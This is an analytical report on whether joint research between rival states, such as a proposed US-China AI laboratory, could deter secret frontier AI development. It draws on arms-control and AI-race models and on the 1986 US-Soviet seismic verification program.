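# Joint research between rival states as a check on secret frontier AI development

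## Secret frontier AI development and how joint research might prevent it

Frontier AI development is the building of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and it is secret when a state hides it from a rival. States can respond to that possibility in familiar ways, by watching each other through satellites, spies or agreed inspections, and by threatening to retaliate. A less familiar response is joint research, in which scientists from both states plan and carry out the work together. This goes further than talks between officials or an exchange of finished reports. For AI, the usual suggestion is joint research on safety, and the most ambitious version is an American-Chinese laboratory, which has only been proposed. Whether joint research would keep a state from building in secret is an open question, and the best evidence on it comes from nuclear and biological weapons.

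### What building frontier AI takes

Developers create a frontier system through a training run, a long computation in which a very large number of chips adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well on its training data. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most powerful systems of 2024 had taken roughly 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size requires specialised AI chips, data centres to house and connect them, and enough electricity to run and cool them. The chips matter most for monitoring because they pass through a narrow supply chain, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out.

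The developer also needs data and skilled people, who have lately had help from coding agents (AI programs that write and run software with little supervision). OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own work in 2026, counts these agents as another input. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

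Much of the fear of a hidden lead comes from figures like these. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, a state that secretly gets a few months ahead could be much further ahead by the time its rival finds out. OpenAI was measuring its own staff and tools, and it still describes humans as central to the work, so nobody has yet demonstrated a runaway lead, but governments plan for the possibility. Wasil and colleagues add that a state that believes it is in a race may not take the time to develop safeguards, so suspicion can do damage even where no secret programme exists.

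### Three forms of secret development

The simplest form of secret development is an undeclared facility. Two states agree to report their large AI data centres, and one builds another without reporting it. The rival can look for it using national technical means, which are satellites, signals intelligence and other tools that don't require the other state's permission. Wasil and colleagues describe how a builder might respond. It could put the site underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant so that its electricity use does not stand out, or fill it with older or domestically made chips. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden sites to be so hard to find that they would prefer to track chips from the factory onwards.

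In undeclared use of a declared facility, the rival knows about the building and may even have counted the chips, but it does not know what they are computing. From outside, a data center answering customers' questions looks much like one training a successor model above an agreed FLOP limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run could also be split across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would be conspicuous alone.

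A state can also train a model at a declared site, perhaps within every agreed limit, and not tell its partner what the model can do. A case from OpenAI suggests how wide the gap can become between what a developer knows about its model and what outsiders know. On 8 September 2026, the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), a solution to a roughly 90-year-old question about fluid motion, and credited it to an internal system. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, quotes the company as saying it tried the problem because of rumours that others had solved such problems and because of "the step change in performance of our internal model". The public learned of this improvement through the solution the model had produced.

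OpenAI released more results on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. OpenAI did not release the model itself, but said it was working to do so responsibly. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model and replicate the results.

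One result took even longer to come out. According to OpenAI's dates, reproduced in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its models wrote a proof on 9 September that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The company announced the proof on 26 October but withheld the 1,147-page text, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. On 25 November, eleven weeks after the date OpenAI gives for the proof, a committee of outside physicists released all the material it still held, including the informal proofs.

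OpenAI is a company, not a state, it broke no agreement, and it disclosed the model's existence itself. It also had good reasons for the delay, since it was waiting for a version of the proof that a computer could check. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's own statement, found that the formal theorem first offered was slightly too weak to support the announcement. Withheld results are awkward between rivals because outsiders cannot tell prudent checking from deliberate concealment, even with satellites or chip counts.

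### Verification, deterrence and trust

Verification is how one party gets evidence that another is following an agreed rule. Deterrence keeps a state from taking an action by making it expect to lose more than it gains. It depends on verification, because a state that expects to go undetected has little reason to fear punishment. A state relies on trust when it has neither evidence nor a credible threat.

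The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put this into a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. In each period the first state can pay a cost k for an attempt that succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The first state keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

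The left side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the total value the agreement saves for the two states, and the bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds, which everyone sees, or because it is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the cheating state could get from a conflict once armed, and V is what it gets if the agreement collapses and punishment follows. The factor δ, just below 1, discounts the future.

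In an invented example without discounting, S is 10, W − V is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, detection has to work one time in three. If that chance doubles and nothing else changes, detection has to work seven times in eight. Detection has to be more reliable when secret work can succeed faster, which is why research done by AI agents matters to arms control as well as to laboratories.

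Coe and Vaynman argue that the parties don't need to trust each other if there is enough monitoring. Why, then, don't rivals simply allow it?

### The transparency-security trade-off

To confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons, an inspector has to see every bunker. She also learns the base's layout, guard posts and weak points. Her government could use that knowledge to attack the base, so the host becomes less safe by proving that it kept the agreement.

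The transparency-security trade-off can make an agreement impossible even when both states would be better off with one. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but too much openness would let the inspecting side gain more by exploiting what it has learned. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected side can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those arms races make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not the share of them that the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman say only that the trade-off caused a "substantial portion" of failures.

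The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being controlled and what else an inspector could see. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't look like anything civilian. Frontier AI is more like a cyber weapon. Hospitals and armies can use the same chips, and the building where an inspector counts them may also hold the weights of the country's best models, customer data and some military work. Closed states have more to fear from any inspection because they generally have more to hide.

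In their model, the two states could also always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, if monitoring exposed nothing except compliance. The usefulness of joint research therefore depends largely on whether it can give each state more evidence of the other's compliance without revealing more that it could exploit.

### What joint research could add, and what it could cost

According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former advocates of binding arms control treaties concluded during the 1990s that cooperative projects and voluntary openness would reduce shared nuclear dangers faster than treaties would. But relations between Washington and Moscow had already improved by then, so the cooperation may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause of greater safety. There is less evidence on AI. Scher and Thiergart leave scientific collaboration out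 of their survey of verification, and the case for it is largely inferred from related subjects.

Joint research might weaken a state's motive for developing frontier AI in secret. A state may do so because it fears that its rival is ahead, or that the rival will lose control of what it builds. Shared work on safety could ease both fears, but it would not deter a government that simply wants to win.

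Joint research could also produce verification tools. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of development, and if only one side built a device, the other might suspect a back door. Engineers from both sides could design such devices and try to break them together. One example is an information barrier, which measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Such tools would let a state prove more while revealing less, so this benefit bears more directly on the trade-off between verification and secrecy than the other possible benefits of joint research.

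Scientists who work together also notice when a colleague stops publishing, or when a visitor asks questions too advanced for his stated work. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and the Navier–Stokes affair shows how quickly gossip can travel among specialists. In Willison's account, a mathematician at New York University and a colleague at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had a breakthrough on 15 August, and by 1 September rumours of solved problems had reached OpenAI. A state can guard against this with small teams and strict secrecy, so a lack of rumours would be only weak evidence that it has no secret project.

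Finally, a partnership gives each side money, data, prestige, and access to the other's best people to lose if it is caught cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it enlarges S. This deters cheating only if the cheat has a real chance of being caught and the injured partner would leave a project that it also values.

The most obvious danger of joint research is that it transfers capability. Much AI safety work is dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. The partner who is behind gains most and can use what it learns in a secret programme. Sometimes news alone is enough to help a competitor. OpenAI began its attempt on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours, and had a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after starting the first agents.

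A joint project can also provide cover for a secret one, because it gives a state a legitimate reason to buy chips, hire specialists and send them abroad. Monitors then have to pick out the purchases meant for the secret project from a larger number of legitimate ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this overlap of civilian and military uses as a general dilemma for cooperation between states.

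Espionage is harder to prevent, because it relies on the same access that makes scientists good observers. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources, and a visiting researcher has more time than an inspector to do this. A government that restricts its guests to a lobby and a seminar room protects its secrets, but it learns equally little about its partner's if the partner imposes the same limits.

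False reassurance may be the danger that gets least attention. The host country chooses which laboratory to open, and visiting researchers who meet candid, friendly colleagues there may draw conclusions about the rest of the country. If their government then spends less on satellites or drops its demand for inspections, the partnership has left it worse informed than it would have been without one.

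These effects differ across the three forms of secret development. A joint team in a declared laboratory can learn almost nothing about an undeclared facility, except through what people let slip. It can do more to help check how declared chips are used, mainly by developing the instruments. Its clearest advantage may be in detecting withheld results, because outside surveillance is nearly useless for this and a knowledgeable colleague might at least sense that something is missing.

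### Four questions for each case

The nuclear and biological cases have outcomes that historians can examine, while the AI cases are still mostly plans and negotiations. The same questions apply to both:

1. What did the partners verify, or what could they verify? Goodwill and frequent visits do not count unless they produced evidence about an agreed rule.
2. What did each side stand to gain? A partner with little to gain has little to lose by cheating.
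3. What leaked? This covers knowledge that one side handed over by agreement as well as what its guests took.
4. Did the cooperation prevent secret work, or help anyone find it? This is the hardest to answer, because a programme that never existed and one that nobody discovered leave the same record.

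## The proposal for a joint American-Chinese AI laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China set up and jointly run the world's best AI laboratory. It would go well beyond joint safety research, building frontier models and giving them to both governments. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, want to remove the reason for a secret programme by making sure that neither country can fall behind the other.

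### From a race to a shared model

Goldstein and Salib argue that if advanced AI brings decisive military power, the country that loses the race could be annihilated in a later war. A country that saw itself falling behind would therefore have a reason to attack before its rival's lead became permanent. They conclude that the United States and China would both be safer if they reached that level of AI at the same time, which would leave the balance of power roughly where it is.

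Goldstein and Salib think arms control, the seemingly obvious way to call off a race, fails for AI. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia limited their strategic nuclear weapons, and each could spend the savings on housing or health care. In their view, a country that gave up frontier AI would lose civilian benefits as well as weapons, because the models with military uses could also speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth.

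Unlike a missile, an AI model is computer code, so one country can copy it for another at almost no cost and still keep the original. The country with the better model could let its rival catch up at any time by sending it the weights. If it always did this, neither country would gain a military advantage from having the best AI.

If the two governments only promised to share their models, neither could be sure that the other had kept its word. A country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one at home, and the other country could not detect this by testing the model it received.

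Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other developer. Each government would have the laboratory's model, so it would know that it had the best model in existence. It would not need to know everything its rival was building at home, as long as it was confident that the rival's own models were worse.

The laboratory would begin as a merger of two leading companies, one from each country. Goldstein and Salib give OpenAI and DeepSeek as an example and suggest the name OpenSeek. It would recruit the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay and the most resources. The two governments would direct their AI investments into it until it owned more computing power than anyone else in the world. Its staff would train one base model and then tune it into an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values.

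The two governments would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. A country with the best model but one ten-thousandth of its rival's chips could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies. An article from the previous month, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), also proposes that the laboratory have two chief executives, one from each country, and that the two governments share control and tax revenue equally.

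The country that is behind gains more from a joint laboratory than the leader does. In the March article, Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles back, might sensibly run, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

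So the smaller American officials believe their country's lead to be, the better the offer looks to them. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, made a rough estimate of that lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. An American official who thinks six months could decide the race would see the laboratory as a gift to China.

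The laboratory's staff, like any joint team at a declared site, would learn almost nothing about training runs elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib accept that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret, but argue that the most powerful systems will probably need industrial facilities too large to hide, and that the partners need to be open only about the very best models. They cite New START's inspections as a precedent, though they concede that those arrangements broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

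### When a secret project pays

Suppose one partner government is considering a secret project. Let V be the value of a secret lead and C the cost of the project. Let P be the loss if the other partner discovers the project, including sanctions and the full value of the partnership. Let d be the chance that the other partner discovers it before the lead becomes usable.

The government pays C whatever happens. With probability 1 − d it gains V, and with probability d it loses P. Its expected gain is therefore

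(1 − d)V − dP − C

Cheating pays when this is greater than zero. Moving the terms that contain d to one side gives V − C > d(V + P), and so

d < (V − C)/(V + P)

The right-hand side is the detection rate the honest partner must reach. This condition uses the same reasoning as Coe and Vaynman's, but for a single decision instead of many periods. The figures below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

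| Situation | V | C | P | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint laboratory | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.60 |
| The laboratory stays clearly ahead | 40 | 10 | 80 | 0.25 |
| A cheater builds on the shared model | 100 | 5 | 80 | 0.53 |

If the laboratory works as Goldstein and Salib intend, the value of a secret lead (V) falls because the rival already has an excellent model, and the penalty for getting caught (P) rises because the cheat loses its place in the laboratory. The partner then has to catch only one secret project in four, down from three in five. Most of the improvement comes from the fall in V. The partner would have to catch one in three if only V had changed, and half if only P had changed.

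The main objection is that the laboratory also gives a cheater a head start. Either government could copy the shared model to a hidden site, train it further and keep the result. It would pay only for the improvement, so C falls to 5. V returns to 100 if even a modest improvement can grow into a decisive lead, which could happen if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Goldstein and Salib call this a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last.

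The partner now has to catch 53% of secret projects, only slightly fewer than it would without the laboratory. Lowering that share to 25% through punishment alone would require raising the penalty, P, from 80 to 280.

A government with no wish to dominate may still cheat if it suspects its rival, because a secret project would insure it against being left behind. The inequality leaves out this risk of staying honest. Suppose the government sees a 50% chance of being left behind and puts that loss at 40. The insurance is then worth 20, which raises V in the second row from 40 to 60 and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 0.25 to about 0.36.

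### How much computing the laboratory would need

One reply to the objection is that the laboratory must hold most of the computing power. A state that cheated, with the same weights but far fewer chips, might get ahead for a few months, but the laboratory would probably overtake it with its next training run. A short lead is worth less than a long one, so V stays low.

The equal division of inference compute weakens this reply. Chips that run models can often train them too, so each government would control a large stock of chips that it could divert to a secret project. If the laboratory keeps a share T of all computing power and the governments split the rest equally, each government gets (1 − T)/2. The laboratory then has more than either government once T exceeds one third.

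But a government that starts from the shared weights may need only a fraction f of the laboratory's computing to pull ahead. If the laboratory holds a share T of the two countries' computing and they split the rest equally, it is then safe only if fT is greater than (1 − T)/2, or T is greater than 1/(1 + 2f). If f is one tenth, also an invented figure, the laboratory has to keep about 83% of the computing, which leaves each country about 8% for its hospitals, companies and everything else. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because it would deprive both countries of the benefits of AI, yet they could also lose a good part of those benefits to a laboratory large enough to be safe from cheating.

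A better method can also make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction. If a researcher made a discovery of that size and told only her own government, it could match the joint laboratory's capabilities at a site with about a seventh of the computing.

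The laboratory therefore depends on people bringing it their best ideas, which raises the credibility problem again. A government could keep its best researchers at home or tell those it sends to withhold some of their ideas. High salaries might attract the best researchers but would do little to stop the withholding. Staff would also take knowledge home with them. Goldstein and Salib welcome such leaks because they want both countries to progress together, but a secret project could use the same knowledge.

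Both governments would also have to deal with companies left out of the merger. The merger takes in one company from each country, but Goldstein and Salib's March article counts at least four American companies at the frontier before DeepSeek's breakthrough. If one of the others openly overtook the laboratory, the laboratory's model would no longer guarantee that the two countries were level, even though nobody had cheated. The governments would have to absorb that company, limit its computing power or make it share its model. The laboratory would therefore still need restrictions on outside development, and each partner would want evidence that the other was enforcing them.

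Neither article specifies where the laboratory's chips would be located. If most of them were in one country, that country could seize them when the partnership ended, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Splitting the chips equally between a site in each country would protect both partners better, although it might make large training runs less efficient.

### What the models of races add

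Economists and philosophers have built formal models of races like this one, and several bear on the laboratory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the rules. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. The team with the highest c − s wins.

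Safety therefore slows a team down. Suppose a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.7. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.8. The less careful team then builds the first powerful AI, and if there is a disaster, everyone ends up with nothing.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can make a race to build AI more dangerous. A joint laboratory should reduce both, because it would merge two of the teams and give each country less reason to fear the other's success.

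The partners in a joint laboratory would also learn a great deal about each other. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the risk of an AI disaster rises as teams learn more about one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualify this result in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which compares races with unknown, private and public capabilities. Rivals compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but they may cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close.

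A joint laboratory would keep the United States and China close in AI capability, and both would know it. This would do little harm while they cooperated. But if the partnership broke up, the two countries would begin a race almost level, well informed about each other and probably on bad terms.

Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, think that close rivals have the best reason to stop racing. The two views are compatible because Goldstein and Salib consider rivals who can agree to stop, whereas the rivals in the formal models have to keep competing. A close race makes an agreement more attractive and the lack of one more dangerous.

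*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which rivals race to put a risky technology into use but can learn more about it if they wait. The option to wait complicates the case for joint safety research. If the laboratory produces useful safety findings every month, its partners have a reason to be patient. But a cheater can also use those findings, and may decide that it can now go ahead with less risk.

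Fudenberg and Koh's model deals directly with secrecy. The players are two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company chooses to develop AI at a speed from zero to one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. They can pace themselves by developing together at speed g, or they can race.

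Suppose each company's progress stays hidden for a time L. A company that secretly switches to full speed, while its rival continues at a fraction g of that speed, builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival sees anything. If g is one half and L is six months, the lead equals three months' work at full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but the cheater keeps that lead.

The effect of the delay depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs once development has gotten ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, the companies can't sustain pacing however quickly they learn of each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing despite any delay. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is below a certain limit.

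Fudenberg and Koh give an equation for this limit. One can solve it for a constant hazard, using values from one of their illustrations: a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3 and g is one half. The longest tolerable delay is about 0.27 units of time for a hazard of 0.75 and about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.90. These units do not correspond to months, but they show that when the danger rises by a fifth, the companies can tolerate more than twice as much secrecy. Governments' beliefs about the danger of AI may therefore matter as much as their ability to monitor each other.

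*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to human-level AI in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage. Its players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because coming second is bad enough to remove much of the value of waiting. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, can slow down and speed up again in response to each other. If real governments are more like the players in the first model, warnings about disaster will do little to slow them, and a joint laboratory would help mainly by making second place less bad.

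Faster monitoring can undermine cooperation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot resume development once they stop, so each would like to wait until it has seen the other stop. Better monitoring reduces what each loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, it can first break an agreement to stop immediately, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

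In this model, trust means believing that the rival is rational, not a player who will never stop. When trust is low, every outcome is a race to disaster. Daily contact in a joint laboratory could raise trust, but a government that planned to cheat would also want its partner to trust it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other with threats. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would have as much reason to fear that it would keep control of the system as that it would lose control. They would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin.

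Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then secretly sabotage the training run by corrupting the data, altering the weights or making chips fail more often. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on the data centre are higher on the ladder, and threats against targets unrelated to AI are at the top.

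A state could try to protect its project by putting it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and rivals would have years to sabotage the work.

In the inequality, sabotage helps ensure that a detected project never produces V, and it adds wrecked equipment to P. It does not raise d, because nobody can sabotage a project they have not found. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that espionage is fairly easy, and say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, but a state hiding a military project would presumably ban both from the project.

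*Against racing to AGI* (a 2025 critique of the race) argues that this kind of deterrence could lead to military escalation. It adds that if better security eventually made AI projects resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. Goldstein and Salib note that experts disagree about whether a country could disable its rival's AI by force without starting a full-scale war.

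Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that a sabotage regime can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Their precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Those cases are weak evidence about two nuclear powers at peace, because the saboteurs were either at war with their target or much stronger than it.

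Sabotage and cooperation can support each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand inspections under threat of attack, since a state would often rather open a data centre to inspectors than lose it. They also propose AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, acting as an information barrier. The threat of sabotage could also protect a joint laboratory by making secret projects outside it riskier.

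### Prohibition

In a draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. They think this might take decades. Countries could continue to use existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. Nobody could keep chips with more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

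The treaty would also restrict research into more capable general AI, because better methods would otherwise make these limits obsolete. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, then after three years a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit could achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost seven times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. To verify the ban, the coalition would interview these people, gather intelligence on their work and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. These inspections could expose some withheld results that staff at a joint laboratory would never see, but only if the cheater used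 its discovery in a monitored run.

Prohibition has mixed effects on the incentive to cheat. A secret project would be the only one at the frontier, so its lead could be worth more than before. But the cheater would have no new shared model to start from and would need chips and researchers that the coalition was not watching. If V is 120, C is 40 and P is 80 (again illustrative values), the coalition has to catch 40% of secret projects. That rate falls between the joint laboratory's good and bad cases, and it would rise quickly if secret work turned out to be cheap.

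Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Scher and colleagues agree that promises are not enough, so their draft treaty relies on tracking chips and lets the coalition disrupt a project if sanctions fail. They still name covert state programmes as one of the main threats to the treaty. They also admit that a government could break out quickly if the world kept its existing chips, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

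The choice between prohibition and a joint laboratory depends largely on which danger is greater. Goldstein and Salib worry most about one country getting powerful AI before the other, and a shared model would prevent that. Scher and colleagues worry most about an AI that nobody can control, which would be just as deadly if two governments owned it. Goldstein and Salib take this risk seriously too, and expect a laboratory without a rival to be more careful. But their laboratory has to stay ahead of every company and possible secret project, which limits how cautious it can be.

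A halt could remove the pressure to race if it came before the joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. By then the coalition would already be tracking the world's AI chips, so a joint laboratory could work slowly without either partner assuming that the other was racing ahead elsewhere.

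## Measuring nuclear tests together: the United States and the Soviet Union, 1986 to 1990

In the late 1980s, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions together near each other's nuclear test sites, while their governments argued over whether the Soviet Union had cheated on a treaty. Unlike the proposed AI laboratory, this joint research took place, and its main purpose was verification.

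### The 150-kiloton limit

The two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons (kt), the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kt. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful nuclear explosions. The US Senate had approved neither treaty by early 1988, but both governments said they would respect the limit.

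American analysts had no instruments at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so their best evidence came from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres through the Earth. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, examines two arguments for this charge. The first is that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became much bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, which suggested that the Soviet Union had obeyed the limit at first and then stopped. But a similar pattern had occurred there in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. The second argument is that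 the biggest Soviet tests produced stronger seismic signals than American tests of 150 kt. Whether this was evidence of cheating depended on the rock at the test sites, which affects how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produces.

### Why the same magnitude can mean different yields

Seismologists convert the size of a seismic wave into a magnitude, and then the magnitude into a yield. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of waves passing through it. The rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. A bomb set off at Semipalatinsk therefore looks bigger from a distance than the same bomb set off in Nevada.

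Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site. In both, m is the magnitude of the P waves, which arrive first, and Y is the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For an explosion with a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kt, more than three times the 150 kt limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kt. The same reading could therefore mean a flagrant violation or a test close to the limit. A 150 kt test should have a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk.

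Neither formula is exact. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) cites a different one for Nevada, 3.87 + 0.86 log Y, which gives a yield of about 390 kt for a magnitude of 6.1, and that would still be a gross violation.

American analysts knew about the difference in the rock and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before converting them to yields, but they disagreed about how large it should be. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, reducing the correction by only 0.2 raises every yield estimated with the first Nevada formula by more than three quarters. Government scientific panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and officials increased it several times.

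With a correction of 0.35, the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 had estimated yields of 140 to 161 kt, averaging almost exactly 150. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150 kt limit. Analysts using the same method got estimates above 150 kt for roughly as many American tests. This would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit, because random error pushes about half of the estimates for 150 kt tests above 150.

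Random error does not help a cheating state much, because the state cannot predict whether an estimate will be too high or too low. Suppose that 95% of estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the true yield, with errors normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. A state that tests ten times at 180 kt then has a 78% chance of producing at least one estimate above 225 kt, compared with 22% for a state that tests ten times at 150 kt.

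An error in the correction for geology is harder to remove, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction and more recordings from far away will not reveal it. Seismologists had to calibrate the test site by recording an explosion there whose yield they knew independently, and for this they needed Soviet cooperation.

### The scientists' agreement of 1986

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban on testing. The stations would also help improve yield estimates under the existing limit.

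Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, the University of Nevada, Reno, and the University of Colorado set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, as *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* describes. The Americans were to run the Kazakh stations with Soviet colleagues.

At first the American team had no nuclear explosions to record in the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported that Moscow was observing its own ban on underground tests until at least 6 August. Another Los Angeles Times report that July (1986) said the Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could monitor any later tests. Thomas Cochran, who headed the American team, thought the Soviets might not want precise measurements of their explosions. He also said his instruments would pick up a secret Soviet test during the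 moratorium.

Soviet scientists were to do the same in the United States. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that Cochran expected them in Nevada by November.

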